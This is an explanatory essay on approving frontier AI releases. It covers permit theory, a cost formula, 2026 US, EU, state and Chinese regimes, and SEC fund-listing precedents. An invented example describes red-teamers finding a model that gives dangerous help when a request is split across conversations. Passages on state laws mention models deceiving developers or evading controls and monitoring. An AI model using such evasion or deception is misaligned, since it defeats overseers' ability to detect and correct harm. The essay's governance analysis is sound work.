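# Case-by-case review versus generic standards for approving frontier AI deployments

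## What is the difference between reviewing each model and setting standards for a class?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. The best-known chatbots and coding assistants run on them. A developer deploys a model by making it available for use, along with its safeguards, tools and access conditions. A model that can help a biologist or a programmer can also help someone who intends harm, so some governments want a say before deployment and have to choose a procedure.

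In case-by-case review, a regulator examines the evidence for each model and decides whether to approve it before release, as medicines agencies do with new drugs. Under a generic standard, the regulator publishes criteria for a class of models, and a developer whose model meets them may release it without separate approval. Similarly, US exchanges may list many funds under generic rules that the securities regulator has accepted.

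Administrative lawyers call these two approaches specific and general permits. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) explains that an activity requiring a specific permit is forbidden until the agency allows it, while a general permit allows the activity until the agency withdraws its approval. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes general permits in *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015) as "granted so long as certain requirements are met" and specific permits as fact-intensive, case-by-case determinations. A general permit is more than an exemption because the agency can still demand information from the people who use it, attach conditions, and require individual review of a particular project.

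### One release under each procedure

Suppose an imaginary developer, Larch, has finished a model named Heron, which writes code and can operate a computer for a user. Larch wants to sell access over the internet and keep Heron's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, on its own servers.

Under case-by-case review, Larch submits an application with the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, a description of the safeguards and a plan for monitoring use after launch. The regulator's staff rerun some of the tests and hire outside specialists to attack the safeguards, which is called red teaming. The specialists discover that Heron gives dangerous help if a user splits a request across several conversations. Larch fixes the fault, argues with the regulator over which customers must prove their identity, and accepts a compromise. Four months after the application, the regulator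 issues a decision that covers only Heron, and Larch launches the model.

Under a generic standard, the regulator does most of its work before Heron exists. It studies a class of models, consults the public and publishes eligibility criteria, which determine whether a model can use the standard or needs individual review. Here, a model must stay on the developer's servers, score below set limits on specified hazard tests and carry specified safeguards. Once Heron is ready, Larch runs the tests, files a notice with the results and launches a week later. No official decides whether Heron may launch, though auditors may check the file afterwards and order Larch to withdraw the model if the results were wrong. If Heron had scored above a limit, Larch would have had to apply for individual review.

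In this second story, nobody finds the fault with split requests unless the criteria happen to include a test for it. But Larch knew the requirements before it trained Heron and could design the model to meet them.

The two procedures therefore differ in when the agency does its work. Biber and Ruhl explain that with a general permit, the agency makes its substantive findings, consults the public and exposes itself to lawsuits when it writes the permit. With specific permits, it does so for each application. Writing a general permit takes substantial work. For example, *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, published in The Regulatory Review, notes that the US Army Corps of Engineers must take its general permits for work in wetlands and waterways through environmental review before anyone can use them. Individual applications also give the agency a growing stock of information about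 the whole industry. Under a general permit without even a notice requirement, the agency does not know who is doing what. But individual applications carry fixed costs in paperwork and legal fees, which burden small firms most.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's veto, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It observes that the main expense is the experiments that come before the decision. The veto gives firms a reason to run those experiments properly, especially firms that will soon submit another product. Replacing case-by-case decisions with a generic standard that requires the same experiments will therefore save less money than one might expect.

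### Clearance by resemblance

A year later Larch finishes Heron 2. Under another procedure, precedent-based clearance, the regulator opens a file on Heron 2 and issues a decision about it, so in form this is individual review. But Larch has to prove something different, that Heron 2 is similar enough to a model already on the market. US regulators use this kind of procedure, called 510(k) clearance, for most medical devices that need their permission. Carpenter and Ezell mention a similar possibility for AI, that a new model with much the same architecture and data as an existing one might not count as a new system.

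| | Case-by-case review | Precedent-based clearance | Generic standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for release | The model's own evidence | Resemblance to an earlier model | Published criteria |
| Who decides before launch | The regulator | The regulator | The developer, subject to later checks |
| When most of the work falls | At each application | At each application, with a comparison in place of a full examination | Before the first release |
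| How a mistake spreads | One model at a time | From a model to its successors | Across the whole class |

Precedent-based clearance differs from generic standards, although both let a product through without a full examination. Under a generic standard, every model faces the same published limits until the regulator changes them. Under precedent-based clearance, the point of comparison can change with each product, so a long series of small, individually reasonable steps can end with a product very different from the first. If a harmful device reaches patients because it resembled an older one, that is evidence about clearing products by resemblance. It is only weak evidence about published limits, which fail in other ways, for instance because the regulator chose the wrong tests.

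### Two meanings of "standard"

In the legal literature, "standard" means nearly the opposite of what it means here. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, uses "rule" for a legal command whose content lawmakers settle in advance and "standard" for one whose content an adjudicator supplies after people have acted. In the usual example, which Fon and Parisi also use in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. A generic standard for AI models is thus a rule in Kaplow's sense. An article by ACUS (2015) similarly likens general permits to agency rules and specific permits to adjudication.

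Kaplow's economic analysis applies here once the terms are clarified. Rules cost more to create than standards, but standards cost more to interpret and apply, both for people deciding how to act and for those who later judge their actions. People also comply better with a command when they can easily learn what it means before they act. Case-by-case review fits this scheme slightly awkwardly, because the regulator decides what is required after Larch has built Heron but before the public can use it.

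In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe the choice for frontier AI as one between principles and rules. A principle might be that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", while a rule would name the evaluation protocol that developers must follow. They advise governments to start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, build expertise quickly, and move towards rules over time. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators are better able to judge a company's practices than to write detailed instructions.

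This seems to support case-by-case review for now, but only partly, because how precisely a regulator words its criteria is a separate question from whether an official must approve a model before launch. A reviewer can examine each model against a vague principle or a precise checklist. Schuett and colleagues take no position on whether developers should need a licence. Their advice does affect generic standards, which have less room for vagueness. If the published criterion is only that a model be "safe", Larch decides on launch day what the word means.

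### Wrong answers and late answers

Any approval procedure can produce a false approval, which lets a harmful model through, or a false refusal, which blocks or delays a safe one. Published criteria that fit the class badly produce both, because some harmful models will pass the named tests and some harmless ones will fail them. Reviewers also make mistakes, but their mistakes vary from one application to the next, whereas a gap in published criteria applies to every model in the class and can be exploited by anyone who looks for it.

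The rate of false approvals depends on how well regulators know what to test for. Carpenter and Ezell say that drug regulators have decades of data on liver damage and know where most of the danger lies. Tests of AI models tend to cover only scenarios that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare them with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Case-by-case review and generic standards both have this weakness, but a reviewer with a new worry can ask for a new test the same day, while an agency may have to consult before adding one to a published standard.

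A three-month delay for a safe model counts as a false refusal because users go without the model and the developer goes without the income for those months, even if the final answer is yes. The size of the loss depends on how long the product stays useful. A few months matter less for a drug that may sell for decades, but if a better model will replace Heron after six months, a three-month review takes up half of Heron's useful life. Delay can also reduce safety when the model awaiting review resists misuse better than the one it would replace. Some delays prevent harm, as when the specialists found Heron's fault, but that benefit is counted separately as a false approval avoided.

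### When a generic standard pays for itself

These costs fit into one inequality. A generic standard is the cheaper procedure when

N × (R − C − E) > F

where

- N is the number of releases, by all developers together, before the standard goes out of date;
- R is the cost of reviewing one model individually;
- C is the cost of checking one model against the standard;
- E is the added error loss per release, meaning the expected loss from false approvals, false refusals and delay under the standard, minus the same loss under review;
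- F is the cost of writing the standard.

Over N releases, individual review costs N × R, while the standard costs F once and C + E for each release. The standard costs less overall when F + N(C + E) < N × R.

In an invented example, setting the standard costs $20 million (F), reviewing a release costs $3 million, and checking a release against the standard costs $0.5 million. With no added error loss, the standard saves $2.5 million per release and recovers its cost after 8 releases. If the standard adds an error loss of $1.5 million per release, the saving drops to $1 million and the standard breaks even after 20 releases. If the added loss is $2.5 million, the saving is zero and the standard never recovers its cost.

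Carpenter and Ezell's point about testing implies a small gap between R and C here. If $2 million of that $3 million review pays for experiments that the standard would also require, a check costs at least $2 million, and breaking even takes at least 20 releases, even with no added errors.

E is the hardest quantity to estimate and probably the most important. An extra one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1.5 billion disaster adds an expected loss of $1.5 million per release. An extra one-in-400 chance of a $1 billion disaster adds $2.5 million, which cancels the saving. No regulator can currently measure such small differences in risk. E can also be negative. If the standard adds $1.5 million in losses from false approvals but avoids $2 million in losses from delay, the saving rises to $3 million and the standard pays for itself by the seventh release.

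This is why Biber and Ruhl say an agency should look first at potential harm and variety. They recommend general permits when the risk of harm is low and instances of an activity are similar, specific permits when the potential harm is great and instances differ, and intermediate designs for mixed cases. E increases with both potential harm and variety.

Technical change works mainly through N. The formal ancestor of the condition above is the model that Fon and Parisi built for legislatures. Leaving out its terms for institutional and environmental complexity, lawmakers choose a level of detail s to maximise

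N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s)

where V is the value of the law each time it applies, C is the cost of applying it, and ω is the rate at which it goes out of date. More detail raises V and lowers C, but makes the law dearer to write and loses more of its worth when circumstances shift. So frequent use favours detailed rules and rapid change favours vaguer ones. When both increase together, the model gives no general answer.

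AI progress can bring more releases and also make existing tests useless, so the release rate and the rate at which standards become outdated may well rise together. The comparison depends on how many releases a standard covers before it becomes outdated. The results below use the same invented costs and assume two eligible releases a month.

| Life of the standard | Releases (N) | Net gain, no added error loss | Net gain, added loss of $1.5m per release |
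|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 | $40m | $4m |
| 6 months | 12 | $10m | −$8m |
| 3 months | 6 | −$5m | −$14m |

If releases came twice as often and the standard lasted half as long, N would not change.

The table favors generic standards by treating a standard as fully sound until it expires. More realistically, criteria decay over time. Suppose the added error loss starts at zero and grows by $0.25 million with each release. The savings then fall from $2.5 million to $2.25 million and so on, reaching zero at the eleventh release. They total $13.75 million, so they never cover the $20 million.

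Slow procedure further shortens a standard's useful life because the technology changes while the agency consults. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI in the United States, Mark and Scher (2025) warn that administrative procedure may prove too burdensome for such a fast-moving field. Removing an outdated standard can also be slow. Biber and Ruhl note that revoking a general permit may require formal public comment, unless the permit has an expiry date and lapses. General permits under the US Clean Water Act expire after at most five years. Permits for AI models would have to expire much sooner, and each replacement would incur F again.

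## How are frontier models cleared for release in 2026?

No US statute requires a developer to get federal approval before releasing a frontier model. But in the summer of 2026, the federal government used export controls to force two models off the market for nearly three weeks, and held back the general release of a third through a request to the company. Congress is considering three bills that would put such powers into law. The European Union, California and New York place general duties on developers without approving individual models, while China reviews AI services one by one.

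### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Most of the order is about defending government computers, but Section 3 deals with new models. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to carry out two tasks.

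The agencies must first develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

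An earlier draft of the order asked for up to 90 days of review before public release, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their releases. The signed order has a 30-day period instead, but it comes before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners. The public release may come later, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model first.

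Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration describes the order as a security measure that leaves industry free. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) agreed that the order imposes no formal obligations on developers, but asked whether officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates".

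### Export controls and a delayed launch

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, Anthropic's other leading model. Export controls let the department require a licence before a company supplies goods, software or technology to foreigners. The public lost all access to both models until July 1, as Conner (2026) recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

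OpenAI had meanwhile finished GPT-5.6 and planned to make it available to everyone. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, describes these events and adds that the administration reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it.

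The think tank argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none does alone. The government decides what requirements a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. Companies have also seen what can happen to a competitor that displeases officials, so a request carries an implied threat. The think tank says the June 12 action starkly contradicts the order signed ten days earlier.

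The order's wording makes the contradiction weaker than that. The disclaimer covers only what Section 3 authorises, and Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give departments. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls without relying on the order. This makes the disclaimer much less reassuring to developers, because the promise of no licensing does not restrain the agency that took Anthropic's models off the market.

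The process also lacks some features of ordinary licensing. No published rule forbids releasing a covered model without a government review, and a developer could in principle decline to take part. The order gives developers no list of requirements, formal decision or route of appeal, all of which licensing laws usually provide, and it expressly creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. GPT-5.6 therefore seems to have gone through case-by-case review without the procedural protections that normally come with it.

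This reading rests on only two episodes within a month, and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wrote both of the most detailed arguments for it, the think tank's article and the one cited above. The think tank says, however, that experts across the political spectrum use the same description. Separately, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects to secrecy and unchecked discretion. Officials could, for instance, count one political party as a trusted partner and exclude the other without anyone outside knowing.

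### What a developer can find out about the test

Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, is preparing to release Heron under this system. Larch knows from the order that the benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that excels at biology but is poor at hacking should not be covered. Larch can ask the government whether Heron is covered. Officials may share their assessment "as appropriate", so they can choose whether to do so.

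The tests are classified, so Larch cannot study them in advance, and the order does not state the score at which a model becomes covered. According to Conner, it was also unknown as of mid-October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

A larger gap would remain even if the benchmark were published. The threshold determines which models the government wants to examine, but not which of them may go on sale. The order doesn't specify what result would lead officials to ask for a limited launch, what Larch could do to satisfy them, or when they must answer. Under a generic standard, Larch could design Heron around known requirements, whereas under this order it can only negotiate after finishing the model.

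### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

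The Accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
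- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. Each will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord.

According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wants companies to monitor their models' alignment (whether the models do what their developers intend) so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

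The Accord does not determine whether a model may be released. The auditor works for the company, and Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, launch a model the next day and still have met the commitment. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so the six companies' standards may differ. The Accord could still help a later approval system, which would need auditors who already know the companies and some experience of which controls work. As of December 2026, it is closer to self-certification, in which a developer declares that its own product meets the rules, except that here the developers also write most of the rules.

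### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues report that all three serious proposals in Congress share the same basic design. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government would gain the power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who does the testing and whether a developer must wait for permission.

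**The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced it on December 3 as part of an AI safety package, according to a release from his office carried by Targeted News Service. Review would be case by case, but independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess developers or their models, would do much of the examining instead of the agency.

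**The FRONTIER Act** also relies on IVOs, but its revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after the discussion draft it was based on. Trahan leads the revised bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Supporters of the July version saw its lack of fixed rules as an advantage. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argued that lawmakers should not try to write perfect rules and freeze them. He preferred a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes.

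Freedman's argument addresses the problem of outdated standards, which was a large part of the case against generic standards in the break-even calculation. But if no binding federal standard defines what counts as safe enough, that decision shifts to the verifiers, and two of them can examine the same model, agree on every test result and still disagree about whether it passes. Developers would then have a reason to look for the more lenient verifier, unless the regulator supervises the verifiers closely.

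The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external deployment, so a developer could not use a new model for its own research before it was tested. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Act would therefore combine generic standards with a case-by-case veto.

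Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then a discussion draft. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs stresses civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the only Republican among the three, emphasises clear rules and outside checks. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking comments on the text, so the mechanism may change.

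The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, most of it would start in July 2028. Until then, the government could halt a model but would lack most of the testing system needed to decide when to do so. Its position would be similar to that of June 2026, except that the decision would have a statutory basis.

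The government can stop a model under either an approval requirement or a power to block, but the two differ when the regulator does nothing. Suppose the agency has too few staff to look at Heron. If Larch needs approval, as under the MONITOR Act, Heron waits, but if the agency has only a power to block, Heron goes on sale. A staff shortage produces false refusals under an approval requirement and false approvals under a power to block. The SAFE AI Act falls between the two, because its evaluators have to test a model before deployment, and a shortage of evaluators could hold up a launch even if nobody objects to it.

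### General duties in Europe and the American states

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on everyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market. Developers have extra duties if their model carries "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on the amount of computation used in training. Under Article 55, they must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model falling into the category, but they do not need the Commission's approval to launch it.

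The Act's language is broad. For example, it requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity without defining "adequate". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a framework for managing risk and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model before putting it on the market. The AI Office may read the report and ask questions, but the developer can launch the model without waiting for a reply. In the terms of Schuett and colleagues, the Act sets out principles, the code moves part of the way towards rules, and the developer is the first to judge whether it has complied.

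The Commission has stronger powers after release. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 also allows it to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A dangerous model could still reach users before the Commission acts, and withdrawal does little good if the developer has published the weights, because people will already have copies.

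In the US, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies signs of an emerging consensus on frontier regulation, centred on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

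California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessment. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and it gives the state no special power to take one off the market.

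SB 53 therefore regulates whether developers follow their frameworks more than what those frameworks contain. If Larch publishes a weak framework and follows it, it has probably done most of what the law requires. Publication exposes weak frameworks to critics, investors and customers, which may push developers to improve them, but no official certifies that a framework is good enough. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) treats California's implementation of the law as important for AI governance well beyond the state.

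New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, takes much the same approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the state laws, incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that a federal draft from June left out models that use deception to evade controls or monitoring. States can use incident reports to identify where the next danger may lie, but developers file them after something has gone wrong.

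### Registration in China

China comes closest to routine individual review, although it reviews services rather than models. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing from any company that offers a service to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes general-purpose chatbots. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and that office passes the file to the national office. The CAC publishes lists of the services it has registered.

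Applicants know a good deal about the test from TC260-003, a technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024. Companies are to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and when testers draw a sample, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and, as a check on overcaution, no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Many of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination and commercial violations, so a pass is little evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

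The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, or about 20 a month. Another 105 software applications that used already registered models had gone through a simpler procedure with provincial offices. Individual review can therefore handle a considerable volume, but the lists can't be used to work out how long each applicant waited, because they give the date of registration and omit the date of application. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the security assessment. Baidu kept its chatbot Ernie Bot largely to invited users from March 2023 and opened it to the public on August 31, when the first approvals came through. Those five and a half months include the time before the Measures took effect, so they are a poor guide to later waits.

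The Measures do not apply to research and development, or to services that are unavailable to the public in mainland China. This leaves a gap for frontier models, because the rules that cover a public chatbot in Beijing do not cover a Chinese laboratory that publishes a model's weights for developers abroad. For services within the Measures' scope, the authorities can order a company to correct a violation and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious.

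### The regimes compared

China and the US federal government have thus both decided case by case, but China has published fairly detailed criteria for its decisions and the US government almost none. The table shows the three bills as they stood in early December 2026.

| Regime | Who decides on release | Published criteria | Timing of the main check | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
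| US federal practice under Order 14409 | Formally the developer; in practice the government had the last word on GPT-5.6 | None for release; the cyber benchmark is classified | Before release | None in the order; export controls under other laws |
| White House Accord | The developer | Broad commitments; companies write their own minimum standards | No link to release dates | None |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The federal regulator, with work by IVOs | The regulator would set up the evaluations | Before release | Refusal of approval |
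| Revised FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer, with verification by IVOs | No binding federal safety standards | No general approval step before release | The government could block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The developer, subject to government tests and a veto | Safety standards set by the government | Before internal or external deployment | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or issue an emergency order |
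| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | The developer | Broad legal duties and a voluntary code | Developer's assessment before release; enforcement mostly after | The Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Duties to publish and follow a framework | Report at release; enforcement after | No specific power; financial penalties |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | Similar duties to California's | Mostly after release | No specific power; financial penalties |
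| China's Interim Measures | The CAC, for each public service | Detailed content and security tests | Before public launch | Refusal of registration; suspension of the service |

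## What happened when financial regulators replaced individual approvals with generic standards?

No AI regulator has yet cleared frontier models under a generic standard, so evidence on how such standards work has to come from other industries. US securities regulation is a useful case because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has switched from individual review to generic standards twice, in 2019 for most exchange-traded funds and in 2025 for trusts that hold cryptocurrencies and other commodities.

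An exchange-traded product (ETP) is a fund or trust whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) are ETPs registered under the Investment Company Act of 1940, which limits borrowing and sets rules for boards and the custody of assets. A trust that holds only gold or bitcoin falls outside that Act because it does not invest mainly in securities. Newspapers call both kinds ETFs, but the legal difference affects almost everything below.

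### How a new product gets listed

US stock exchanges write their own rules, but the SEC must approve changes to them. Under individual approval, an exchange that wants to list a new exchange-traded product (ETP) files a proposed rule change. The SEC publishes the proposal, takes comments and decides whether it complies with the Securities Exchange Act, which requires exchange rules to be designed to prevent fraud and manipulation and to protect investors.

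The SEC has 45 days from publication to decide and can extend that to 90. If it opens formal proceedings, it has 180 days and can extend that to 240. If it misses the last deadline, the proposal counts as approved. A staff shortage therefore cannot delay a listing indefinitely, whereas it could delay a model indefinitely under the MONITOR Act. However, an exchange that expects a refusal can withdraw its filing and submit a new one, which restarts the deadlines.

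In December 1998 the SEC created an exception, Rule 19b-4(e). Under it, a new product does not count as a rule change if the SEC has already approved the exchange's listing standards, trading rules and procedures for that class of product, and the exchange has a surveillance programme for the class. The exchange decides whether the product qualifies, and must post basic facts about it on its website within five business days after trading begins (SEC 2025, order on commodity trusts).

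### Three hundred orders and one rule

Each ETF sponsor also needed an SEC order exempting it from parts of the 1940 Act, because the Act did not provide for the way ETF shares work. The shares trade at market prices, like those of a company, but large brokers can also exchange them for the fund's assets. The SEC issued the first order in 1992 and more than 300 in all, according to its *Exchange-Traded Funds* (2019), the release that adopted Rule 6c-11.

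SEC staff found that the median application took 213 days, based on orders issued between January 2007 and April 2019 and excluding leveraged funds. The fastest tenth took 87 days or less and the slowest tenth took 669 days or more, partly because some applications were more complex. Staff estimated the direct cost of a typical application at about $100,000, mostly in legal fees.

Only some new funds faced these waits. From 2000 onwards, an order also covered the sponsor's future ETFs, provided they kept to its terms. An established sponsor could therefore launch more funds without applying again, while a newcomer waited seven months or more to launch its first. Since 2007, the SEC had issued about 29 orders a year, while the industry had added about 137 funds a year. Individual approval was already partly generic, since each sponsor's order set a standard for its later funds.

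When the SEC approved exchange-traded funds (ETFs) individually, two sponsors could run the same kind of fund under different restrictions because one had applied earlier. A broker that wants new ETF shares usually delivers a basket of securities in return. The SEC's orders from 1996 to 2006 did not expressly require the basket to mirror the fund's portfolio, but from about 2006 the agency wrote increasingly tight limits on baskets into new orders.

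Rule 6c-11 set the same conditions for most ETFs. A fund that meets them needs no exemptive order, and the SEC withdrew the orders it had already issued to funds the rule covers. It kept individual orders for less standard funds, including leveraged funds and those that do not publish their holdings daily.

The rule saved little in direct application costs. At 29 applications a year and $100,000 each, the savings came to $2.9 million a year, in an industry that held $3.3 trillion at the end of 2018. The rule mattered more because it shortened the wait and gave competitors equal terms.

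The SEC also had unusually good information when it wrote the rule. It had supervised ETFs for 27 years, and most already did what it planned to require. When staff checked 150 randomly selected ETFs, all of them published their full holdings every day, even though some orders did not require it. The SEC still took eleven years to adopt an ETF rule after first proposing one in 2008. A delay that long would have made criteria for AI models obsolete, but the ETF criteria still applied because an ETF that tracks a share index works much the same way as it did in 2008.

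### Ten years without a spot bitcoin product

Individual review produced a more serious inconsistency in the treatment of bitcoin. In July 2013, the investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss filed to offer shares in a trust that would hold bitcoin itself, which made it a spot product. The SEC issued its first formal refusal of a spot bitcoin product in March 2017 and its last on March 10, 2023, and it approved none in between.

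The SEC based its refusals on a test meant to guard against manipulation. An exchange had to show that it had a surveillance-sharing agreement with "a regulated market of significant size" related to bitcoin. Such an agreement lets the exchange find out who traded and when, which helps it detect attempts to rig the price. The SEC had looked for similar agreements for earlier commodity products, and it argued that it was treating bitcoin consistently.

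Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from the March 2023 refusal (summarised in Baker McKenzie, 2023). They pointed out that the bitcoin market had developed since the first refusal while the SEC's analysis had stayed the same. They mainly objected that the SEC treated bitcoin products differently from every other commodity ETP. Uyeda later wrote that the SEC had made it "virtually impossible" for an exchange to pass the test for spot bitcoin.

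The SEC had meanwhile approved ETPs that held bitcoin futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. The asset manager Grayscale sued after the SEC refused its spot application. In August 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Grayscale because the SEC had not explained why it treated the two kinds of product differently. Spot and futures prices moved almost in lockstep, and both products relied on the same surveillance agreement with the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The law firm Carlton Fields says the decision compelled the agency to approve spot bitcoin and ether products in 2024.

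The court found that the SEC had treated similar products differently without an adequate reason, not that bitcoin was safe from manipulation. Individual review is meant to fit each decision to the product, but for six years the SEC rejected exchanges' proposals in separate orders while approving a close substitute. Published criteria would have made the unequal treatment easier to see and challenge, and would have forced the SEC to say earlier what evidence would be enough.

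Uyeda warned that the approval's flawed reasoning "could reverberate for years to come", because exchanges and the SEC look to past orders when they prepare new ones.

### The criteria of September 2025

On September 17, 2025, the SEC approved nearly identical generic standards for Nasdaq, Cboe BZX and NYSE Arca, which the exchanges had drafted themselves. Dechert (2025), a law firm, suggests that the number of new proposals and the SEC's growing familiarity with crypto products may both have prompted the change. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, notes that the change brought commodity ETPs closer to ETFs, which already had a streamlined route.

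Under the standards, each commodity in a trust must meet at least one of three criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance group | The commodity trades on a market that belongs to the Intermarket Surveillance Group, through which exchanges share trading data, and the listing exchange can obtain data on that trading | Must continue to hold |
| Futures | A futures contract on the commodity has been available for at least six months on a regulated US futures exchange that shares surveillance data with the listing exchange | Must continue to hold |
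| Existing ETF | An ETF designed to have at least 40% of its net asset value exposed to the commodity trades on a US stock exchange | Need hold only at listing |

A trust that aims for a multiple of an asset's return, or for the opposite of its return, cannot use the standard. A trust that does use it must publish its holdings each day. If less than 85% of its assets are readily available to pay departing investors, it must also adopt written policies for managing the risk that it cannot pay them. If it is affiliated with a business that can influence the commodity's price, it must keep inside information from passing between them. An exchange can halt trading in a product that breaks the conditions or remove it, and a product outside the criteria can still seek individual approval.

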